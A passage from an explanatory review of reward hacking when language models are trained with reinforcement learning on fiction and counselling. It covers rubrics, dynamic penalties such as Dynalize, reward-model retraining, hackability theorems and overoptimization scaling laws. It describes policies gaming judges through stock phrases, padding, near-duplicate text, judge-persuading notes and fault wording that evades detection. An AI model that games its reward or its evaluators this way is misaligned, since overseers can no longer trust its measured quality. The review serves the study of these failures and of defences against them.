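| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| GRPO with the scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

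In another comparison, the researchers kept their own algorithm but replaced the pairwise judge with the scalar model. People preferred the version trained with the pairwise judge 62.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the choice of judge matters. But the pairwise judge was also 14 points more accurate, so the result doesn't show that comparing stories in pairs is better in itself.

The evaluation also gives little evidence about reward hacking, because readers who see one pair at a time can miss a device that appears in every story. Li and colleagues don't count repeated phrases, plots or appended explanations.

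They do show that length fell during training, from more than 3,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,500, and conclude that good storytelling doesn't need verbosity. But the curves are for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the sizes of the judges, and the caption describes them as training dynamics of the generative reward model. So the curves show the judges writing shorter analyses, and aren't evidence that the stories got shorter or that this kind of reward removes length bias.

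The researchers also changed the size of the reward according to the model's entropy, or uncertainty about its next words. They call an output confident if its entropy is at or below the batch median, and uncertain otherwise.

| Verdict | Reward for a confident output | Reward for an uncertain output |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the reference | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Not better than the reference | −1.5 | −1.0 |

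The weights are meant to make the model learn less from patterns it has already mastered. For stories, this could reduce the reward for a stock opening that the policy writes almost automatically. But for any given verdict, the weights also give a higher reward to text generated with more uncertainty, so a policy could raise its reward by becoming less predictable without writing better. When Li and colleagues trained the largest judge with these weights, its entropy rose steadily. They see this as healthy exploration, and people preferred stories from the weighted version to stories from an unweighted one 58.9% of the time. So the incentive doesn't seem to have ruined the stories in this run, but it could become a problem with longer training.

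### POLARIS: a detailed rubric and human references

Rajendhran and colleagues based most of the merits and faults in their rubric on narrative research and earlier benchmarks. Others, including the faults for stock phrases and predictable plots, came from comparing machine-written stories with human ones. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, supports each mark with evidence from the story. Judging cost about $60 for a 160-step run, far less than collecting human preferences to train a reward model.

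The researchers started from Qwen3.5-9B and used 1,388 short stories from 100 published anthologies, with prompts that Gemini 3 Flash inferred from the stories. They worried that the policy's stories would come to score so similarly that training would stall, so for each prompt they added the original human story to the five the policy wrote. The judge scored all six the same way.

The human story doesn't affect the group's average $\mu$ or standard deviation $\sigma$, which come only from the policy's five stories. If the human story's reward is $r^*$, its advantage is

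$$A^* = \alpha\,\frac{r^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps and then stays there. Suppose the policy's stories score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the human story scores 0.65. The average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.071. The human story's advantage is $0.4 \times 0.25 / 0.071 = 1.41$, the same as that of the policy's best story.

If the standard deviation of the policy's scores fell to 0.01, the human story's advantage would rise to 10, while the policy's best story could get at most 2. The update would then mostly train the policy to imitate the human story. This keeps training going when the policy's stories are hard to tell apart, and it may pull the policy away from its own habits.

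This anchor depends on the judge scoring human writing higher than the policy's. If the policy found an exploit that raised its average above 0.65, the human story would have a negative advantage and the update would make human prose less likely. Judges do sometimes score model writing higher. In a test with GPT-5.4 as the judge, human stories scored 68.7 on the rubric, while GPT-5.4's own stories scored 72.4. The trained POLARIS model scored only 52.1, so the updates probably still made human prose more likely for most prompts.

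Li and colleagues also use human writing during reinforcement learning, but they combine the reward with ordinary training on excerpts from published novels. Their model therefore keeps learning from the excerpts even when the judge would rank them below the model's own stories. The effect of this training should be harder to reverse with an exploit, though it limits how far the policy can improve on the excerpts.

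Imitation alone failed badly for POLARIS. The table shows scores on the training rubric and a related benchmark, EQ-Bench Longform, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

| Training | Rubric, all lengths | Rubric, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 |
| Imitating the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 |
| GRPO with the rubric | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 |
| GRPO with the rubric and human references | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 |

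The rubric produced nearly all of the improvement, 31.2 of the 33.6 points. Human references added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on the longest requests. Rajendhran and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller of these gains could be due to chance.

Adding human stories also creates a risk of copying. The researchers found no long copied passages in 500 attempts when they gave the model only a prompt. When they also supplied the training example's reasoning and the story's opening, the model reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly in 6–7% of cases.

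Two people each rated the same 60 texts, which included stories and other writing. In their overall ratings, with ties counted as half a win, the trained model had a win rate of 67.5% against the starting model and 51.2% against the larger Qwen3.5-27B. With so few texts, the margin of error on each figure is 10 points or more. The raters didn't compare the versions with and without human references, so the only evidence that the references help comes from language models' marks.

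The policy may have learned to match preferences peculiar to its training judge, Gemini 3 Flash. When that judge compared stories in pairs on EQ-Bench's creative prompts, the POLARIS model ranked third of 14, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash itself. When GPT-5.4 marked stories on the same benchmark against a rubric, POLARIS scored 70.3, below Gemini 3.1 Pro at 73.8 and Gemini 3 Flash at 75.0. Rajendhran and colleagues argue that Gemini 3 Flash can't be favouring its own writing, because it ranked its own stories below those of POLARIS. That is true, but the policy had been trained for 160 steps to do well with this judge. Pairwise rankings and rubric scores can also differ for other reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

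Purple prose is the most obvious fault that remained after training with the rubric. During training, the judge found much less generic language, drift and over-explanation, but the decline in overwrought language was less clear. Human raters complained of heavy, jargon-filled writing and contradictory details. In one story, a hacker describes a first date in terms of firewalls and packet loss. One rater liked the idea but found the story illogical, and the other got no sense of the date. Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that the habit may come from the starting model. Another possibility is that the rubric rewards some sentences for their distinctive voice and also penalises them as overwrought.

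### Changing the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. If a tidy list at the top of every answer satisfies the criterion "well organised", the policy earns credit for it on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* makes the target less stable by removing random criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. It scores all rollouts for the same prompt on the same criteria, since otherwise a text could win because its criteria were easier.

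Dropout leaves the average reward from an exploit unchanged. With a full rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, an exploit that satisfies one of them always adds 0.1 to the reward. If dropout keeps five criteria, the exploit adds 0.2 half of the time and nothing otherwise, which is still 0.1 on average. But the reward becomes irregular, and *Rubric Dropout* argues that this makes it harder for the policy to settle on a shortcut. The paper presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The argument also doesn't apply to a note that convinces the judge that a text meets every criterion, because such a note gets full reward whichever criteria remain.

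The experiments covered medical and scientific questions, not creative writing. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to separate test questions. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with late scores averaged over steps 400–600.

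| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, the peak scores with and without dropout hardly differ, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain almost nothing from dropout. Finding the peak requires a second judge, though, and dropout offers some protection to developers without one. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical score late in training slightly worse than using the full rubric.

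Another method gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. In medicine, it scored 27.0 late in training, lower than with no change. The policy may be just learning to exploit those criteria, in which case the extra weight speeds up the exploit.

Dropout also works poorly when several criteria reward the same behaviour. If two criteria both ask for clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the requirement for clear organisation disappears 50% of the time. Block dropout further raised the scores the stronger judge gave in both subjects and at every model size.

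For stories, criteria can be connected even when their wording differs. The POLARIS rubric includes a merit for a distinctive voice and a fault for overwrought language. A training step that kept only the merit would reward purple prose without any deduction. Other steps would keep only the fault, so the average would stay the same, but the two criteria check each other only when both are present. Developers would probably have to group such pairs by hand.

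## Penalties written while training runs

A rubric can deduct points only for faults that its writers listed before training. Baldo and colleagues start with an empty list of faults and have a language model add to it while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, uses a reward model as the main source of reward and subtracts points for faults that the model seems to score highly. GLM 5.2's list of repentant villains, sentimental epilogues and other story patterns comes from a Dynalize run.

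### How Dynalize updates its list

A round of updates begins every five training steps and runs in the background while training continues:

1. GLM 5.2 receives 32 stories from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts, with their reward-model scores. Labels mark the stories that scored above their group's average.
2. It proposes a fault that high-scoring stories have and low-scoring ones lack, or nothing if it finds no clear case.
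3. Dynalize drops the proposal unless the fault appears under at least two prompts.
4. Another language-model call compares the proposal with the active penalties and rejects it if one of them already covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty joins the list in each round.
5. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new story against all active penalties in a single pass.
6. Dynalize retires a penalty when none of the sampled stories from a step shows the fault.

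The reward for a story $y$ written to a prompt $x$ at step $t$ is then

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the set of active penalties, and $h_j$ is 1 if the smaller model finds fault $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each fault therefore costs half a point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a story that leads another by half a point has a 62% chance of being the one a reader prefers, so one penalty cancels a fairly modest lead.

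In this invented group, penalties change which story the update favours:

| Story | Reward-model score | Faults found | Advantage without penalties | Reward with penalties | Advantage with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.4 | 2 | +0.4 | 11.4 | −0.1 |
| B | 12.2 | 1 | +0.2 | 11.7 | +0.2 |
| C | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | +0.5 |
| D | 11.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 10.9 | −0.6 |

Without penalties, the update encourages story A the most and story C has no effect. With them, it slightly discourages A and encourages C the most. Story B's advantage stays the same despite its fault, because the penalties lower both its reward and the group's average by half a point.

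For the same reason, a penalty has no effect once every story in a group contains the exploit, so Dynalize has to detect the exploit while some stories still lack it.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used penalties written from rollouts before Dynalize did. It trained a model to write research reports, and at each step a language model wrote new criteria from those reports. Some were negative, such as one against copying search results word for word to improve the citation score. DR Tulu drops any criterion that gives every report the same score, whether all of the reports have the fault or none does. Dynalize drops a penalty only when no story has the fault. If every story has it, the penalty stays on the list and takes effect once a story avoids the fault.

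### Results for stories and counselling

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on stories by comparing it with their 200-step run on the LitBench reward model alone, using the same starting model and prompts for both. They made the same comparison on a counselling task, in which the policy writes a counsellor's next reply and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In MindEval, the benchmark for that task, a judge rates simulated conversations with 50 patient profiles on a scale from 1 to 6.

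| | Stories: reward model only | Stories: Dynalize | Counselling: reward model only | Counselling: Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Benchmark score, average over steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Benchmark score, last step | 54.8 | 60.5 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Reward-model score, average over steps 150–200 | 12.19 | 10.93 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

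On EQ-Bench, the story benchmark, Dynalize finished 5.7 points ahead of the policy trained on the reward model alone, partly because that policy had declined by the last step. Its best checkpoint scored 58.9, only 1.6 points below Dynalize's final policy. For a developer who monitors a benchmark and keeps the best checkpoint, the comparison between best checkpoints, 62.1 against 58.9, is a better estimate of what the penalties add.

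The reward model and the benchmark give different policies the higher score. By the end of training, the policy without penalties led by 1.26 points on the reward model. For two stories written to the same prompt, a gap of that size would mean the reward model predicts that 78% of readers prefer the higher-scoring one. Baldo and colleagues treat the benchmark as the better guide to quality, but a blind comparison by human readers would show more directly which policy writes better.

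A lower reward-model score could also mean that the penalties only slowed training. *Rubric Dropout* checks for this by tracking the full training reward along with the outside judge's score. Slower training alone wouldn't explain the results in the story runs, because the policy without penalties also had lower reward-model scores earlier in training, yet none of its checkpoints reached 62.1 on the benchmark.

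Chance could explain some of the difference, because repeated evaluations of one model don't give identical scores. In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated two trained models five times each on the same story benchmark and found standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.5 points. If scores in the Dynalize experiment vary as much, the difference between two checkpoints would have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.1 points. The final lead of 5.7 points would then be too large for evaluation noise to explain, but noise could more easily explain the lead of 3.2 points between the best checkpoints.

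These figures don't include differences between training runs, which could be larger. Baldo and colleagues report one run with penalties and one without for each setting. They tested four settings, including the two extra counselling tests described below, and Dynalize did better in all of them. If penalties made no difference, that would happen by luck one time in 16. This is reasonable evidence that the method helps in general, but the evidence for stories comes from a single pair of runs.

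### Does the judge share the penalty writer's taste?

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, and only one of the two policies was trained to avoid what it penalized. GLM 5.2's preferences could therefore account for part of the gap between the policies.

For counselling, this doesn't seem to be a serious problem. The two other judges that put Dynalize ahead at the end of training also put it ahead at the best checkpoints, by 0.28 and 0.23 points, compared with 0.23 under GLM 5.2. Baldo and colleagues could fill the same gap for stories with little work, since another judge would need to mark only 96 stories per checkpoint.

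The counselling scores also show where the improvement came from. MindEval averages five criteria, including whether replies sound natural and avoid formulas.

| MindEval criterion | Reward model only | Dynalize | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.54 | 3.73 | +0.19 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 3.98 | 4.32 | +0.34 |
| Assessment and response | 3.37 | 3.72 | +0.35 |
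| Therapeutic relationship | 3.51 | 3.79 | +0.28 |
| Natural, non-formulaic communication | 2.52 | 3.66 | +1.14 |

The last criterion accounts for half of the total gain, which is unsurprising because many of the penalties target formulaic wording. The smaller gains on the other four criteria suggest that the penalties did more than remove verbal tics.

### What happened to the penalised faults

The clearest evidence that a penalty changed the policy's behaviour comes from counselling replies that open with "Okay". Without penalties, this opening spread to most replies. With Dynalize, it spread in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered it was added. Counting opening words doesn't require a judge, so the policy can't have produced this result by disguising the fault.

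Rare faults often disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, and Dynalize then retired their penalties. Common faults persisted at low rates until the end. When the team checked the final policies against all 20 counselling penalties, replies from the Dynalize policy triggered fewer than two on average, compared with more than four for the other policy. But this check used the same judge that had applied the penalties in training. If the policy had learned to word faults so that this judge missed them, the count would be too low.

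Removing a penalty gives the judge less to read, but it also lets the model gain reward from the fault again. Padding returned to the story list at step 45, after its first penalty had lapsed. A more cautious rule might keep a penalty until several consecutive samples were free of the fault.

The duplicate check also misses some overlap. The story list has separate entries for excessive length, excessive length with repeated confrontations, and endings that go on too long. If all three are active, a long story with several confrontations and a drawn-out epilogue could lose 1.5 points for what is largely one fault. One of these entries also requires comparing the story with shorter ones in the same group, but the judge sees only one story.

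### Longer conversations didn't prevent hacking

A reward model that scores one reply at a time may fail to detect a habit that would be obvious over a whole conversation, so Baldo and colleagues tested training over several turns, though only for counselling. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash played the patient, and the policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation. The reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, and the reward was the average of these scores.

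The policy still hacked the reward. With the reward model alone, its MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. With Dynalize, the MindEval score stayed high. GLM 5.2 recorded 13 faults in this run, some of which had appeared before.

Dynalize deducts each penalty only once per conversation, however many replies show the fault, and this has an odd side effect. Suppose a stock phrase raises the score of any reply that contains it by $g$ points. If the policy uses the phrase in $m$ of its four replies, the average score rises by $mg/4$ and the penalty costs 0.5, so the phrase pays off when

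$$g > \frac{2}{m}$$

A phrase that appears in one reply has to add more than 2 points to be worth using, while a phrase that appears in all four has to add only 0.5 to each. The rule therefore discourages occasional use more than constant repetition, which is the opposite of what a reader would want. Deducting a quarter of the penalty for each reply that contains the phrase would remove the incentive to repeat it.

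### Retraining the reward model didn't prevent it either

The penalties show what the reward model gets wrong, so developers could use them to correct it. Baldo and colleagues tried this in the counselling task as well. Using replies from earlier training, they paired a good reply with a faulty reply to the same message. Good replies triggered no penalties and had reward-model scores in the top quarter, while faulty replies triggered at least one penalty. This produced about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the roughly 30,000 original pairs before training a new reward model.

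The new model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, almost the same as the old model's 78.48%. When the new model was the only source of reward, the MindEval score again rose and then declined. Dynalize again did better than the reward model alone.

Baldo and colleagues report that the faults GLM 5.2 found with the new reward model were mostly different from the earlier ones. Their lists only partly support this, because at least five of the 15 new entries closely match faults that the retraining was meant to remove. Two describe replies that ask several questions at once, two describe replies that repeat the patient's words before asking a question, and one describes long explanations of the clinical reasons for a topic. The retraining had apparently not fully removed the reward model's old preferences.

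The retraining itself may have caused some of the other faults, such as one-word or fragmentary replies like "Night." Most of the original 20 penalties concerned unnecessary words, so the good replies in the new pairs were probably shorter on average than the faulty ones. A reward model could learn from such pairs to prefer short replies, and a policy could then exploit that preference. Pairs of equal length would have helped guard against this.

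The new pairs also preserved many of the old reward model's preferences, because every good reply had to score well with the old model. Exploits that GLM 5.2 hadn't yet noticed could therefore appear among the good examples. The experiment shows only that one round of retraining on these pairs was not enough. Repeated rounds or new judgements by psychologists might still work better. Dynalize has a practical advantage over both, because it can add a penalty without retraining the reward model or restarting the policy.

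### Catching an exploit early enough

Dynalize can penalise only faults that already appear in the policy's stories. If a fault occurs in 5% of stories, regardless of the prompt, it appears under at least two of the 16 sampled prompts in about 47% of rounds. For a fault in 10% of stories, the figure is 84%. GLM 5.2 also has to detect the fault each time, so an exploit may have to appear in about a tenth of stories before Dynalize is likely to catch it quickly.

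That is probably soon enough for most exploits. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, the fastest-spreading word habit took nearly 30 steps to go from 20% to 60% of outputs, which would give Dynalize five or six rounds to respond. But when several exploits spread at once, Dynalize could take longer to penalize some of them because it can add only one new penalty per round.

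Other researchers try to find exploits before training starts. *RubricArmor* uses one language model to write a poor answer that gets full marks under the current rubric. A second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and a third revises the rubric until the answer loses marks. After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. These tests covered subjects such as mathematics, code and safety, but not fiction. The first model may also miss exploits that a policy would find over thousands of rollouts.

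Blocking one exploit can also just lead to another. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained small policies on mathematics with judges that accepted certain worthless answers. When a rule rejected the answer that had taken over an earlier run, exploitation began 10 to 20 steps later with a different answer. The story penalties in Dynalize fit this pattern, as GLM 5.2 was still adding new ones at steps 175 and 180.

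### When a penalty forbids a legitimate device

GLM 5.2 determines what counts as a fault by comparing the policy's stories with one another, without an example of good writing. Its instructions are to be cautious and to return nothing if it would otherwise penalise genuine quality. Its list still includes some devices that good fiction uses, such as refrains and invented documents.

Evidence from another task suggests that such verdicts are often unreliable. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model decide whether answers to ordinary user requests were exploiting the rubrics used to score them. People agreed with 99.1% of the model's decisions when it could compare an answer with a good reference answer, but with only 67.1% when it had no reference.

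Changing a rubric badly can make training worse than leaving it alone. On InfoBench, a test of instruction following, a policy scored 81.2 with fixed rubrics, 82.9 when the rubrics changed with the help of references, and 77.4 when they changed without them. CARE gives no reward to an answer that breaks one of its new rules, so mistaken rules do more harm there than under Dynalize. Dynalize deducts half a point, so a story with an effective refrain can still come out ahead if the reward model scores it highly enough.

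GLM 5.2 could read a few popular human-written stories from LitBench as references before proposing a penalty. If invented documents were common in good human stories, that would be a reason not to penalize them. References would probably help less than they did in CARE, because a story has no single correct form, but they would let GLM 5.2 compare the policy's stories with human ones.

### The cost of judging every story

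A 200-step run needs about 102,000 extra judgements, one for every story. The judge checks all penalties in one pass, so a longer list makes each pass longer but doesn't add more passes. The judge is also about the same size as the policy. Proposing penalties adds much less overhead, because it happens only about 40 times in a run and training doesn't have to wait for it. AMARIS also revises its criteria in the background, which made training about 5% longer, compared with about 92% longer when training waited for every update.

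Developers might be able to reuse penalties from an earlier run instead of rediscovering them each time. Wu and colleagues tested this in AMARIS by training a policy from the start with the final criteria from an earlier run. On WritingBench, that policy scored 59.9, compared with 60.3 when the criteria changed during training and 57.1 with the initial criteria throughout. Most of the benefit therefore came from the better criteria rather than the timing of their introduction.

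A similar test of Dynalize would start a new run with all 15 story penalties active. The test would need the retirement rule switched off, because the rule would otherwise remove most of the penalties before the policy began to show the faults they target. If the policy then found new exploits, developers would still need to look for new penalties in every run.

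## Can every exploit be closed?

Whether developers can ever stop looking for new penalties depends on what they want to guarantee. The weakest guarantee is that they can suppress a known exploit. A stronger one is that no harmful exploit will appear within a certain amount of training, and the strongest is that the scorer has no exploits at all.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Developers can suppress a named exploit | A count of the exploit and its close variants, using a method that played no part in training |
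| No harmful exploit appears within a given number of steps | Several runs of that length, with an independent measure of quality throughout |
| The scorer has no exploits | A mathematical proof, because a later run might find an exploit that earlier runs missed |

There is good evidence that developers can suppress known exploits. For example, one penalty stopped the spread of counselling replies that open with "Okay". But variants of them can still go undetected. LongWriter-Zero's policy, for instance, got around the repetition rules by writing near-duplicate passages.

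A developer planning a 200-step run mostly needs to know that nothing harmful will appear in those 200 steps. Several clean runs would support that claim, but only for the same starting model, prompts and run length. The claim that a scorer has no exploits is much stronger, and it is almost certainly false for practical scorers.

### Why almost every scorer has exploits

Skalse and colleagues compare a policy's average score, $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$, with its average true quality, $J_r(\pi)$. A scorer is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

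$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi) < J_{\tilde r}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi')$$

A change from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the score and lower the quality.

Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a policy together with all policies whose probabilities differ only slightly from its own. On such a set, an unhackable scorer must rank all the policies in exactly the order of their true quality, except in the trivial cases where all the policies have the same score or all have the same true quality.

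The theorem covers the set of all policies and the set of all policies that score within a fixed margin of the maximum, so considering only high-scoring policies doesn't avoid its conclusion. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Language models can meet these conditions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. With a limit on length, there are finitely many states and actions.

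An example shows why the condition is so restrictive. Suppose a story gains 2 points of true quality for a coherent plot and 1 point for fresh language, while the scorer gives 1 point for a coherent plot and none for fresh language.

| Policy | Stories with coherent plots | Stories with fresh language | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

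Policy B scores higher, although its stories are much worse on average. This reversal can happen only because a policy can mix different kinds of story. If each policy had to write the same kind every time, there would be only four policies, and the scorer would never rank a worse one above a better one, though it would give some of them the same score. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, some imperfect but useful scorer is unhackable. Their result doesn't guarantee that a given reward model is unhackable.

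The definition also covers errors too small to matter. If the scorer gave 1.9 points for a coherent plot and 1 for fresh language, it would still be hackable. A policy could write coherent plots 10 percentage points less often and fresh language 19.5 percentage points more often, which would raise its score by 0.005 and lower its quality by 0.005. Yet a policy with the maximum score would write only coherent stories in fresh language, which is also the best possible result.

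The theorem shows that exploits exist under a strict definition, which Skalse and colleagues say is arguably too strict. It does not show that training will find them or that they will do much harm. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting how far training optimises a learned reward, and validating the resulting policy before deployment.

A weaker definition of hackability makes guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that the rewards its method produces aren't hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. Optimising them therefore can't leave the policy worse than it started, though the policy could still lose most of what it had gained.

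Even a scorer that met the theorem's condition might not be safe for fiction. The theorem treats true quality as an average over single texts, so it leaves out the harm of repeating a device across many stories.

### How quality rises and then falls

Practical scorers are hackable, so developers need to know how far they can train before quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for general instructions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

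They define the distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score follows

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and the scorer picks the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change, and the formula is

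$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two formulas. Quality rises with distance at first, while $\alpha$ dominates, then falls as the term with $\beta$ grows. The table uses the reinforcement learning formula with invented values, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
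|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 8.0 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 16.0 | 256 | −0.87 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the location and height of the peak:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, always about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a run whose quality peaked at step 100 would return to its starting quality around step 270.

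The researchers attribute most of the decline in quality to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Random errors in the scorer don't explain the decline because, under the researchers' assumptions about noise, picking higher-scoring responses would still improve quality, just by less than the scores suggest.

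Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$. If $\beta$ fell from 0.2 to 0.16 in the example, the peak would move from a distance of 4.5 to 8.4, and the maximum gain would rise from 0.90 to 1.34. A better reward model therefore raises the peak and delays the decline, but under this formula the gain always declines eventually.

The formulas are empirical, not derived from theory. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope. All the policies were versions of GPT-3, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the scorer.

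The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's answers. Correcting for length changed the relationship between distance and quality, but it didn't prevent quality from declining and may have made the decline worse, so length can't have been the only exploit.

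### A theorem about picking the best of several texts

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study methods that select among finished texts. They prove that as selection becomes stronger, for example as $n$ increases in best-of-$n$, the average true quality of the selected text either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once.

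The theorem allows four outcomes. True quality can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, depending on how it varies with the score. Yang and colleagues describe only the first when they summarise the theorem as a proof that true performance improves and eventually declines.

Even the claim of a single turn seems too broad. The theorem allows any bounded, non-negative true quality, and some cases turn twice. Suppose a story's quality is 1 if its score lies between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the selected story is then

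$$0.6^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$$

This rises from 0.101 for a single story to 0.112 for the best of two, falls to 0.014 for the best of 12, and reaches 0.632 for the best of 1,000. The example is contrived, but it meets the stated conditions. The conclusion does hold for best-of-$n$ if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does in the usual pattern of hacking.

The theorem also has little bearing on actual training runs. It applies to the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective because that solution reweights the starting model's texts by their scores. A real GRPO run changes the model step by step and may never reach that solution.

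HedgeTune, the practical part of the work, is a method that estimates where quality peaks and sets the strength of selection accordingly. In one test, the scorer misjudged only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. A gentler form of selection, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring response, then achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about 50. But HedgeTune needs a sample of texts with true scores, which for stories would mean paying readers to score them.

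### Reward models designed to resist exploits

Developers can try to build a reward model with fewer faults instead of limiting optimisation. None of the experiments in this table focused on fiction.

| Method | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five reward models | Summaries and chat replies | 90% win rate in best-of-$n$ summaries, compared with 85.3% for a single model |
| Adversarial training | General prompts | Three times as many training steps without signs of hacking |
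| Causal rubrics | Chat, safety and reasoning | Up to 5.4% higher average accuracy on RewardBench |

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they don't all make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. Models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data but often disagreed about text from optimised policies. Ensembles worked best when their members were pretrained separately. When the members differed only in the final stage of training, the win rate was 87.3%.

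The ensembles failed when every member had the same preference. Lists appeared in about 8% of the chat replies in the preference data, but in roughly 50% of replies after training with an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, since fewer claims meant fewer possible errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when text differs greatly from their training data. An ensemble trained on LitBench could have the same problem, because all its members would learn from the same Reddit votes.

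Adversarial training searches for faults in the reward model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to write text that the target reward model would score highly and a second one would score very low. They then added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with one of these texts as the rejected response, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

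Several leading reward models gave high scores to responses without punctuation or with random text in the middle. These faults resemble the garbled passages in some high-scoring stories, which suggests that adversarial training could help against the worst breakdowns in fiction. But the search for such responses depends on a second reward model giving them low scores. If both models score sentimental epilogues highly, the search won't target them. Even if one kind of attack fails, others might still succeed.

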